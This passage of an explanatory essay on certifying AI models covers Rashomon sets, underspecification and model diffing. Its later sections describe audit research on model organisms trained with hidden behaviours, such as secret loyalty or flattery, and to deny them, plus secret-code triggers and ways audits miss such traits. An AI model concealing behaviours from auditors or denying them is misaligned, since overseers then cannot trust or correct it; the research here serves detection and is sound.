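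Winter and colleagues concede most of this. They write that reproducing a calculation doesn't make it interpretable, and that a person may be unable to understand the process as a whole. Their certification scheme doesn't require this understanding. It covers low-risk systems trained on examples with known answers, and it requires sound development practice and a minimum level of performance that is statistically significant. Such a certificate can be useful, but it relies heavily on test scores, so it has the weaknesses of testing.

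### Trusting a record without an explanation

Some philosophers doubt that a certifier needs to understand a model at all. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often manages without such understanding. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it worked. Regulators approve some medical devices on similar grounds. A year before London, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had developed a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism. If these philosophers are right, an evaluator could in principle reach an absolute judgement with black-box access alone.

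Duede only partly agrees with them. He thinks opacity is harmless when a model merely suggests ideas that people then justify by other means. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. It was right 78% of the time, against 25% for chance, and the mathematicians worked out which three geometric quantities mattered most to its predictions. They used these to form a conjecture, and any resulting theorem would depend on an ordinary proof, not on the network. A medical diagnosis is different because the model's output is itself the claim. Duede says that a good score on held-out data usually falls short of what most disciplines count as justification, and that nobody has yet established a better basis for trusting such outputs without understanding the network.

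Emily Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty suggests a more specific objection. She argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's complexity, often limits scientific understanding. The same lack of evidence can undermine a good record. A classifier that recognises a disease by the hospital's label on the scan may do very well, then fail when another hospital uses it.

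Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder reply in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that the work around a model can supply this evidence without anyone examining the model's internals. In their example, volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, and researchers trained a classifier on the results and ran it on the full archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails. Astronomers, who already knew what an asteroid trail looks like, checked these and confirmed only 1,701, about two thirds. The case therefore supports trust in the classifier together with its checkers much more than trust in the classifier alone.

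Doboszewski and Elder set conditions for relying on an opaque method. Its training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and its users must keep track of biases that its design may introduce. In familiar areas, scientists must test the method against established results before relying on it. In new areas, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

Cosmology shows why the range of training data matters. A model learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, with an accuracy of up to 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different family of simulations. Black-hole imaging could have a similar problem. PRIMO, a method that has produced a sharper picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87, learned from about 30,000 snapshots of simulated black holes. When astronomers compared simulations of this type with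 the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, none of them satisfied all eleven observational tests. This mismatch between simulations and observations could bias a PRIMO image of that black hole, even though PRIMO is less opaque than a deep neural network.

This reply works well for astronomy, where independent methods exist and an error is unlikely to hurt anybody. These conditions are much harder to meet for a chatbot, because people use it for requests that no benchmark covers and can't have an expert check every answer. Comparing its answers with another chatbot's is a poor substitute for an independent method, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

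### What can be proved and what users want

Gross and colleagues can prove a model's accuracy because they can state precisely what they are proving. Every list of four numbers has one correct answer, and every list is equally likely. Their method would work with any other formally defined measure of performance. Nobody has a formula that marks each reply in open-ended use as safe or unsafe, or a description of everything that people will type.

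Researchers therefore tend to prove properties that they can define, such as stability under small changes. Suppose a future verifier proved that replacing words with synonyms never changes whether chatbot C refuses any of 1,000 dangerous requests. The proof would rule out one kind of attack on those requests, but it would not cover the same requests in another language or split into several harmless-looking questions. A chatbot that complied with every dangerous request would also pass, because its behaviour would never change.

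Stability isn't always desirable either. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, the most active features for a sentence concern growing a pathogen, and after a synonym swap they concern workplace culture. The researchers count this as a failure of interpretation because they treat the two sentences as having the same meaning. But a dictionary synonym can change what a sentence means, and then a model should respond differently. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how well people decide which changes shouldn't affect the answer.

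The gap is smaller where people can write down both the goal and the possible inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. For a chatbot, an evaluator can still issue a narrow statistical certificate like the one imagined for model B, if the test requests are a fair sample of the kinds the certificate lists. The official would still have to decide what to do about other kinds of requests.

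## What does a whole class of equally accurate models show that one model cannot?

Analysts who study many equally accurate models together can see whether those models give different answers about the same person, which a test or proof about one model can't show. They can also see what they couldn't learn from one model alone: which of its behaviors any accurate model would share and which arose by chance in training.

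Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon Effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. An analyst who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and usually many of them predict almost equally well. Breiman gave three example equations with errors within 1% of each other. Together they use 14 different variables, and no variable appears in all three. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, with different random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

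### Defining the set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this observation into a formal definition:

Rashomon set = every model f in F for which average loss of f ≤ average loss of the reference model + ε

The analyst has to choose four things:

- **F** is the class of models under consideration, such as all decision trees with fewer than six splits.
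- **The loss** measures how bad a prediction is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.
- **The reference model** sets the standard of accuracy. It might be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses.
- **ε** is how much worse than the reference model a model may be and still count as good.

The best model in F would be the natural reference, but nobody knows for certain which one it is. Any other reference model from F gives a set at least as large, so the analyst doesn't lose any good models by using it.

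### How much do good models rely on a variable?

Fisher and colleagues first measure how much one model relies on one variable. They scramble the variable by giving each person a value that belongs to somebody else, and see how much worse the predictions become:

model reliance = average loss with the variable scrambled / average loss with the original data

A reliance of 1 means that the model does just as well without the information, and a reliance of 2 means that its loss doubles without it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance of any model in the Rashomon set. If even the highest value is close to 1, analysts can drop the variable with little effect on accuracy. If the lowest value is large, every good model in the class depends on it.

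Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers and knows two things about each:

| Missed a payment? | High card balance? | Borrowers | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 425 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 25 |
| No | No | 450 | 25 |

There are 16 possible rules for predicting default from two yes-or-no facts. Four of them are right about 900 borrowers, and none of the others is right about more than 500. With a margin of, say, two percentage points, the Rashomon set therefore contains these four rules:

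| Predict default if the borrower has… | Error rate | Error rate with missed payments scrambled | Reliance on missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| a missed payment | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| a high balance | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| both | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| either | 10% | 30% | 3 |

The range from 1 to 5 shows that missed payments are useful but that a good rule can do without them. Card balance has the same range, although no good rule can ignore both card balance and missed payments. An analyst who had only one rule would conclude from the first that missed payments are essential, or from the second that they are irrelevant, and would be right about that rule.

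Now suppose that among the 100 borrowers with only one warning sign, all 50 who missed a payment defaulted and none of the others did. The first rule's error rate falls to 5%, and no other rule comes within two points of it. Scrambling missed payments would raise its error rate to 50%, so the lowest and highest reliance are both 10. In this case, the bank can't predict as accurately without missed payments.

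Real data can look more like the first case. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several types of model on loan data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Four of them had nearly the same accuracy but relied on different variables:

| Type of model | Accuracy | Reliance on an outside risk estimate | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on share of credit limit in use |
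|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Scrambling the values for the share of the credit limit in use raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but did not change the additive model's loss.

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest. They calculated how much any good stand-in model in a broad class could rely on race and sex, whereas ProPublica had used a single stand-in. They concluded that these variables and their proxies were probably not the main factors in the score. Their method assumes that at least one good stand-in relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, but not that any stand-in works the same way as COMPAS. This is a weaker assumption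 than ProPublica's, but outsiders still can't check it while the COMPAS formula is secret.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about patients

The bank's four rules agree about 900 borrowers. For the other 100, the decision depends on which rule the bank happened to adopt.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, looked for the same problem in medical imaging. They trained 50 models for each combination of five datasets (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays) and four neural network designs. Within each group of 50, the models differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Confidence intervals for accuracy distinguished only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group.

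That figure makes the models look more alike than they are. The breast ultrasound test has only 156 images, so the intervals are wide. The best model of one design had an error rate of 9.6%, and another model would have needed a rate of about 22% before their intervals stopped overlapping. Comparing intervals also ignores that all the models were tested on the same images. The team's paired test, which counts the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, found many more differences. For one design on CT scans, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best. This test probably makes the models look more different than they are, because the best of 50 models is likely to have been lucky on those images. Even so, every group contained models that the paired test couldn't distinguish from the best.

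Disagreement about individual images varied widely between groups. At least one of the 50 models dissented on 1.2% of images in the most stable group, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least stable, which classified breast ultrasounds. Two models drawn at random from the same group disagreed on only about 0.4% of the blood cell images and 11% of the ultrasounds, but for a patient in that 11%, the diagnosis depends on a model's random starting weights.

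Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models, giving an answer only when they all agree, and referring the other cases to a doctor. This usually made predictions more stable, though not for two of the four designs on breast ultrasounds.

Comparing two models from the least stable group would reveal, on average, less than half of each model's errors. According to the published averages, models in that group were wrong on 11.5% of images, and two of them disagreed on 10.6%. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, exactly one model is wrong whenever two disagree. Disagreements therefore account for an average of 5.3 points of each model's error rate, and both models are wrong on the remaining 6.2% of images. A pair that answered only when both models agreed would answer 89.4% of cases and be wrong in about 7% of them, compared with 11.5% for a single model answering every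 case.

### Underspecification

Models that do equally well on ordinary test data can also behave differently in use. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many such models. They ran stress tests, which check models under conditions the ordinary test leaves out, such as photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Their cases included eye and skin images, predictions from health records, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. As Rudin and colleagues report, changing only the random seed could greatly alter the final model's behaviour.

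Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Comparing the standard scores would have shown the copies nearly tied, and certifying one copy's standard score would have missed this weakness.

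Training a large chatbot 100 times would be far too expensive, so researchers mostly compare models from different companies. These differ in design and training data as well as by chance, so they aren't a Rashomon set in the formal sense. The overlap in their mistakes still gives some idea of how often their answers differ. If chatbots B and C from the earlier examples shared wrong answers as often as the average pair on HELM, they would give different answers to 381 of their 2,000 questions, or 19%, even though their scores are only two points apart. Only one would be right on 266 of these, and both would be wrong in different ways on the other 115.

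Because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, disagreement between chatbots may become a less useful warning of error as they improve.

### Choosing among equals

When many models are equally accurate, an organisation can choose between them on other grounds, such as fairness. Under American discrimination law, a bank whose model approves fewer women than men can argue that the gap is a business necessity because it needs the model's accuracy. That defence fails if somebody shows that an equally effective model has a smaller gap. Studying the bank's model alone can't show whether such a model exists. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, found that a model drawn at random from the Rashomon set is usually much less fair than the fairest one in it, so a bank has to search for fairer models deliberately.

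Rudin argues that a large set of accurate models probably contains at least one that is interpretable, and she wants organisations to look for it. With such a model, evaluators could examine the reasoning directly and wouldn't have to compare black boxes or certify one.

Rudin and colleagues explain why sets of equally accurate models should often be large. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that no record contains, such as a later illness. Because of this noise, a complicated model can easily fit chance patterns in the training data and then fail on new cases, so analysts have to use a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of that class is nearly as accurate as its best model.

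We can picture each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, and the Rashomon set has room for 20 balls of radius δ that don't overlap, then each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least 20 simple models.

There is good evidence from data about people's records that simple models can be as accurate as complicated ones. On the FICO data, a decision tree with only seven end points was about 72% accurate, which matches the more complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but according to Rudin, a list of three rules is about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Newer algorithms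 can find every good model in some simple classes, so an expert can look through the models for one that makes sense. One such search on the COMPAS data found 1,365 small decision trees.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

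### Does the argument work for images and text?

Breiman believed that accuracy usually requires complexity. He compared single decision trees with forests, which combine the votes of many trees. In letter recognition, a forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that his method built each tree by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best one, which was hardly possible on the computers of 1984. She also distinguishes problems where the input settles the answer, such as whether a picture contains a chair, from noisy problems, such as predicting behaviour, where two people with identical records may act differently. Two of Breiman's own results fit this distinction, since the forest helped much less on diabetes data than on letters, reducing the error rate only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

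Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, and she counts both as problems with little noise. For images, she proposes building interpretability into the network. One design for identifying birds compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were based on. The comparisons are part of the model's calculation, so a user can see which parts of the photograph affected the result and what the network matched them to. But a deep network still computes the similarities, and a user can't easily tell why it rates two throats as similar.

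Besides noise, Rudin's argument requires that simple models be able to imitate complicated ones closely. Otherwise, the balls in the geometric step may contain no simple models. This condition probably explains the difficulty with images and text better than noise does. Lockfisch and colleagues found many networks with similar accuracy on medical images, but that doesn't mean a short list of rules about pixels would do as well. Text is noisy in one sense, since many different words can reasonably come next in a sentence, yet nobody has written a chatbot simple enough to fit on a page. Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model, and for now these include the chatbots that an official would most like to understand.

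### What depends on the analyst's choices

A claim that every good model relies on a variable holds only for the chosen class of models. If the bank added income to its records, a new rule might predict just as well without using missed payments.

The choice of margin ε can also make missed payments look essential or dispensable in the same records. In the second version of the bank's data, the lowest reliance on missed payments is 10 with a margin of two points. With five points, the rules that use both facts also qualify, and the lowest reliance falls to 3.25. With ten points, the rule based only on card balance qualifies too, and the lowest reliance is 1.

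A wider margin can also make the average model in the set less accurate. Dai and colleagues prove that when the dataset is large, ε is small and the class places no restrictions on the models, the average model is less accurate than the best one by the whole margin. This is because there are many more ways to be slightly worse than the best model than to match it. Suppose the best model makes predictions about 1,000 people, and changing any one of them lowers accuracy by the same small amount. There are about 99 times as many ways to change ten predictions as to change nine. If the margin allows up to ten changes, nearly all the models in the set will differ from the best model on ten predictions.

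For large neural networks, analysts can only sample the set of equally accurate models. Fisher and colleagues call the exact calculation of model class reliance for neural networks an open problem. Lockfisch and colleagues varied only the starting weights of the last layer, so their 50 models per group probably understate how much good models can differ. A sample can prove that two good models disagree about a patient, but even if all the sampled models agree, other good models might not.

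The Rashomon set is also defined in relative terms, since a model qualifies if it performs about as well as a reference model, however good or bad that model is. The FICO models belong together because they are all about 73% accurate, so each is wrong about more than a quarter of borrowers. An interpretable model from the set is easier to check, and a reader may notice a foolish rule that no test would have caught. But someone still has to decide whether its error rate is acceptable for the intended use, and show that the rate will hold for new borrowers.

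## Is the difference between two models easier to understand than one model?

Studying a Rashomon set can show that two equally accurate models disagree, but it doesn't explain what differs inside them. Model diffing tries to supply that explanation by finding and interpreting differences in two models' behaviour or internals, instead of studying one model alone.

When programmers update a program, a "diff" tool lists the lines that changed, so a reviewer can read 50 lines instead of a million. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) argues that safety reviewers could review a new AI model the same way.

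The argument is most persuasive for fine-tuning, which trains a base model further on far fewer examples than it first learned from, for instance to turn it into a chatbot. According to earlier studies reviewed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), fine-tuning leaves a model's weights very close to their old values and mostly adjusts abilities the model already had. If people trust the old model and the new one differs only slightly, reviewing the change should take much less work than reviewing the whole new model.

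*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity Team, which described it in 2018. Team member Chris Olah presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Two methods based on features followed in 2024. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took a list of features that describes the base model, trained it further on the fine-tuned model, and looked for features that changed. Lindsey and colleagues instead built one list for both models at once.

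### How a crosscoder works

Their tool was the crosscoder, which can cover one layer from each of two models as well as many layers of one. To compare models A and B, it works like this:

1. Give both models the same text and record their activations at the chosen layer. This produces two lists of numbers, aᴬ and aᴮ.
2. Calculate a strength fᵢ for each feature i from both lists together. For any one piece of text, most strengths are zero.
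3. Rebuild each model's activations from the features. Every feature has a direction in each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. The rebuilt activations of model A are the sum of fᵢ × dᵢᴬ over all features, plus a constant. Those of model B use the same strengths with B's directions.
4. Repeat this over many texts, adjusting the directions and the calculation of strengths to make the loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖aᴬ − rebuilt aᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − rebuilt aᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

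The double bars mean length. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations. The last term is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

After training, the analyst compares the lengths of each feature's two directions:

relative norm = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If the lengths are 1.2 in A and 1.1 in B, the relative norm is 0.52, so both models use the feature. If they are 1.2 and 0.03, the relative norm is 0.98, and the analyst classes the feature as exclusive to A. A value near 0 means the feature is exclusive to B.

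Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand features, so together they made up less than 1% of the total. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes little. But most of the exclusive features weren't immediately interpretable, and the team presented the work as preliminary.

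### False differences

Some of the differences a crosscoder reports don't exist. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of a small Google model, Gemma 2, and found that many features that looked exclusive to the chat version were present in both. They traced the errors to the penalty in the crosscoder's training loss.

One error is shrinkage. Suppose a concept appears with strength 3 in the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.9 in the base model's. If the crosscoder rebuilds a strength of s as x, this adds

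(s − x)² + λx

to the loss. The sum is lowest when x = s − λ/2, or when x is zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 2, the crosscoder rebuilds the 3 as 2 and the 0.9 as zero. The feature then looks completely exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although the base model has the same concept at 30% of the strength.

The penalty also doesn't prevent duplicates. A shared feature with strength 10 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 10 × (1 + 1) = 20, before multiplying by λ. Two separate features of strength 10, one for each model, have a penalty of 10 × 1 + 10 × 1, which is also 20. Both options rebuild the activations equally well, so one shared concept can show up as two differences.

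Minder and colleagues' correction, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features per example, averaged over a batch. Shrinking a direction then brings no benefit, and a pair of duplicates uses two of the allowed places instead of the one a shared feature would need. They also introduced a check called latent scaling, which takes a feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and calculates how much of it best fits each model's activations. The base model's amount divided by the fine-tuned model's is near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example, this ratio would be 0.3.

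An opposite bias remains after the correction. Training favours shared features because each one helps to rebuild two sets of activations at once, so it can overlook real differences. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also found that exclusive features tended to be active on a large share of texts and to mix several concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

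### Models with different architectures

A new model often has a different architecture from the one it replaces, so the two have no common base for comparison. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for such cases. It divides its list of features into three parts before training starts. In the main experiments, 6,554 features could describe only model A, another 6,554 could describe only model B, and the remaining 117,964 were shared. A feature in A's part has no direction in B, so training can't turn it into a shared one.

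Researchers must also record the two models' activations at the same point in the text. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and one model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken matched the shortest stretches of text that ended at the same point in both models and used the activations from the last token of each. This worked for over 99% of the texts they checked.

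The researchers first tried the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than the standard one, but usually with more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

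They then compared two pairs of real models and tested the most interesting features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model generates text.

| Models compared | Exclusive feature | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism, in Llama | Llama asserts American superiority | No notable effect |
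| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, in Qwen | Qwen produces pro-government propaganda | Qwen discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Copyright refusal, in GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | GPT-OSS attempts copyrighted song lyrics, but mostly makes them up |
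| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, in DeepSeek | DeepSeek produces propaganda | DeepSeek gives less censored answers |

In a test on 30 prompts, the two political features from the first pair had strong effects in their own models and almost none in the other. This is good evidence that the features influence behaviour. The second discovery of Communist Party alignment adds less evidence than it seems to, because DeepSeek's model is built on a Qwen3 model.

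Anthropic reports that the method found Qwen's Communist Party feature in five out of five runs and Llama's American exceptionalism feature in four out of five. Three of the runs reserved 5% of the features for each model and differed only in their random starting point, while the other two reserved 3% and 1%. More specific features, such as one for the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. Even if all five runs had used the same percentage, five successes out of five would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

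A single comparison can flag thousands of features, and Anthropic says only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. For example, one of Llama's most exclusive features was about floating islands. The number of flagged features also doesn't measure how different two models are, because the researchers decide in advance how many places to reserve for them. To find the features in the table, the researchers searched automatically written descriptions for anything concerning, then tested the candidates. They could easily miss a harmful feature if its description was dull or inaccurate.

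The copyright feature is better evidence than the Communist Party alignment feature that the method can find something new. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that the copyright feature surprised them, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political features. Anthropic nevertheless presents Communist Party alignment as an "unknown unknown", a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

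An exclusive feature doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no matching direction for Communist Party alignment. Llama could still represent the same ideas in another way.

### Traces of narrow training

Researchers don't have a list of a real model's hidden behaviours, so they often test diffing on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did this with 33 model organisms, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

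The researchers gave the base and fine-tuned models 10,000 random web texts, subtracted one model's activations from the other's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the results. They translated this average difference into words and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. One fine-tuned model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its difference translated into words such as "culinary", and when the researchers steered the model with it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about a method for baking cakes.

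Another model organism was trained only on sequences of numbers, which still passed on a preference for cats. Reading the training data would not have revealed this preference, but the difference in activations translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The researchers then asked a GPT-5 agent to work out what each organism had learned. An agent with the activation results identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and it did over 30 times better on specific details.

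These results probably make diffing look more useful than it is. The organisms' training examples mostly shared one subject, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted and became biased towards that subject whatever the text was about. When the researchers removed this constant difference, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot covers many subjects, so it may not leave such an obvious trace.

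### Looking for behaviours that models deny

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It uses 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit to it when asked. Some learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and others from demonstrations.

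*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference, tried two methods on these models. The first works on the weights. Fine-tuning changes a table of weights W into a new table W′, and mathematicians can write the change as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each σ is the size of a pattern, each u is a direction in the layer's output, and each v is a direction in its input. The method keeps only the first pattern. This isolates the hidden behaviour if the behaviour is concentrated in that pattern and the other effects of training are spread across the smaller ones.

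The method did much better than earlier ones on models trained on synthetic documents, but little better than the baseline on models trained on transcripts showing the behaviour. This suggests that its success depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

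The second method, adversarial decoding, needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. It amplifies the differences between the fine-tuned model's scores and those of a reference model, which produces revealing words that the fine-tuned model would otherwise almost never produce. It performed as well as the method that uses the weights. It also worked when the reference was a model with a prompt about safety instead of the original base model.

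### Training a model to describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns diffing into a question-answering task. A method is given a model, a fine-tuned version of it and a question about how they differ, and must answer correctly in ordinary language. Anyone can test such a method by fine-tuning a model in a known way and checking the answer.

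Their solution is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. For one experiment they made 4,760 fine-tuned models, each trained on its own topic, such as basketball. A model brought up its topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models, then attached it to the other 100 and asked each what topic it had been trained on. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

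| Method | Average mark, code as trigger | Average mark, invisible character as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions and guess the topic | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| Ask with the adapter attached | 4.76 | 4.66 |

The adapter had never seen the invisible character in training, so it had learned more than how to spot a particular kind of code. But it needed thousands of examples of the same kind of change. The team trained another adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and neither adapter was any use at the other's task. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect wouldn't know which adapter to train.

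### Comparing what the models write

Diffing can be done from models' replies alone, without access to their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave both models 1,000 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. In the simpler approach, a language model described how each pair of replies differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis. In the other, a separate reader model processed the replies, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

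A judge tested each hypothesis on 500 new requests. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of requests for which one model's reply showed the behaviour more than the other's, and its accuracy is how often, in those cases, that model was the predicted one. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 requests).

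The two approaches had similar accuracy and frequency across three experiments, but the simpler one usually described differences in more useful terms. For example, both found that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often than the stable version, in 13.9% of replies compared with 0.7%. The language model described the tables, while the features led to a hypothesis about vertical bars and hyphens. Neither approach required anyone to suspect the difference beforehand.

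This means that a method based on features should have to beat a language model that only reads the replies. It doesn't show that access to internals is useless, because the features came from a reader model processing text, not from the two models being compared.

A fixed set of requests will miss behaviour that none of them triggers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore built agents that write their own requests, send them to both models and test their hypotheses over up to ten rounds. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, the agents reported that the older model often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while the newer one did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. When the two models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference.

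The team also directly tested whether comparison helps. It made small changes to a model's behaviour in certain situations, then gave one agent access to both the original and altered models and another agent access only to the altered one. The agent with both models almost always did better. In one example, the altered model indented Python code differently whenever the request mentioned an animal. The agent with both models noticed the indentation but not the connection with animals. The agent with only the altered model instead reported that all the cats and dogs in the model's stories were called Barnaby.

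This is the clearest evidence that a difference between two models can be easier to find than the same behaviour in a single model. However, the researchers chose subtle changes for this test because agents with only one model had often noticed the more obvious ones.

The agents failed on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had learned to assume that its user is female. They noticed that its replies were shorter and had less formatting, but they missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues had tested a model with the same hidden assumption and also missed it with both of their approaches. They later found that the model never stated the assumption when responding to their requests, and that access to its internals might have revealed it. Google DeepMind attributes the agents' failure to the model organism, whose training had also caused more noticeable changes. That may be a fair defence of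 the agents, but a developer's real update could also contain a serious change that is hard to notice among many obvious ones.

### Flaws in the unchanged part

The story about Barnaby also shows that a comparison leaves out what the two models share. The researchers had changed only the indentation, so the original model probably overused the name too, and an agent looking for differences was right to ignore it. The same agent would also have ignored a dangerous habit that both models shared.

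Fine-tuned models are especially likely to share flaws with their reference, because they start from its weights. Suppose chatbot B gives dangerous advice about medicine doses in one conversation out of 500, and nobody has noticed. If its developer fine-tunes B to make C and the fault survives, even a perfect list of the differences between B and C won't include it. This is the bad-lot objection again, so the evidence that B is acceptable has to come from outside the comparison.

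A reference model from another company helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw. Jiralerspong and Bricken found Communist Party alignment by comparing each Chinese model with an American one. If they had compared Qwen with DeepSeek, the feature might well have ended up in the shared part of the list, where nobody would have looked for it.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot every month and accepts any update that raises the rate of harmful replies by no more than 0.1 percentage points. After a year, the rate could be 1.2 points higher, even though every update passed review. Comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous one would catch this, but reviewers would then have a larger difference to examine every month.

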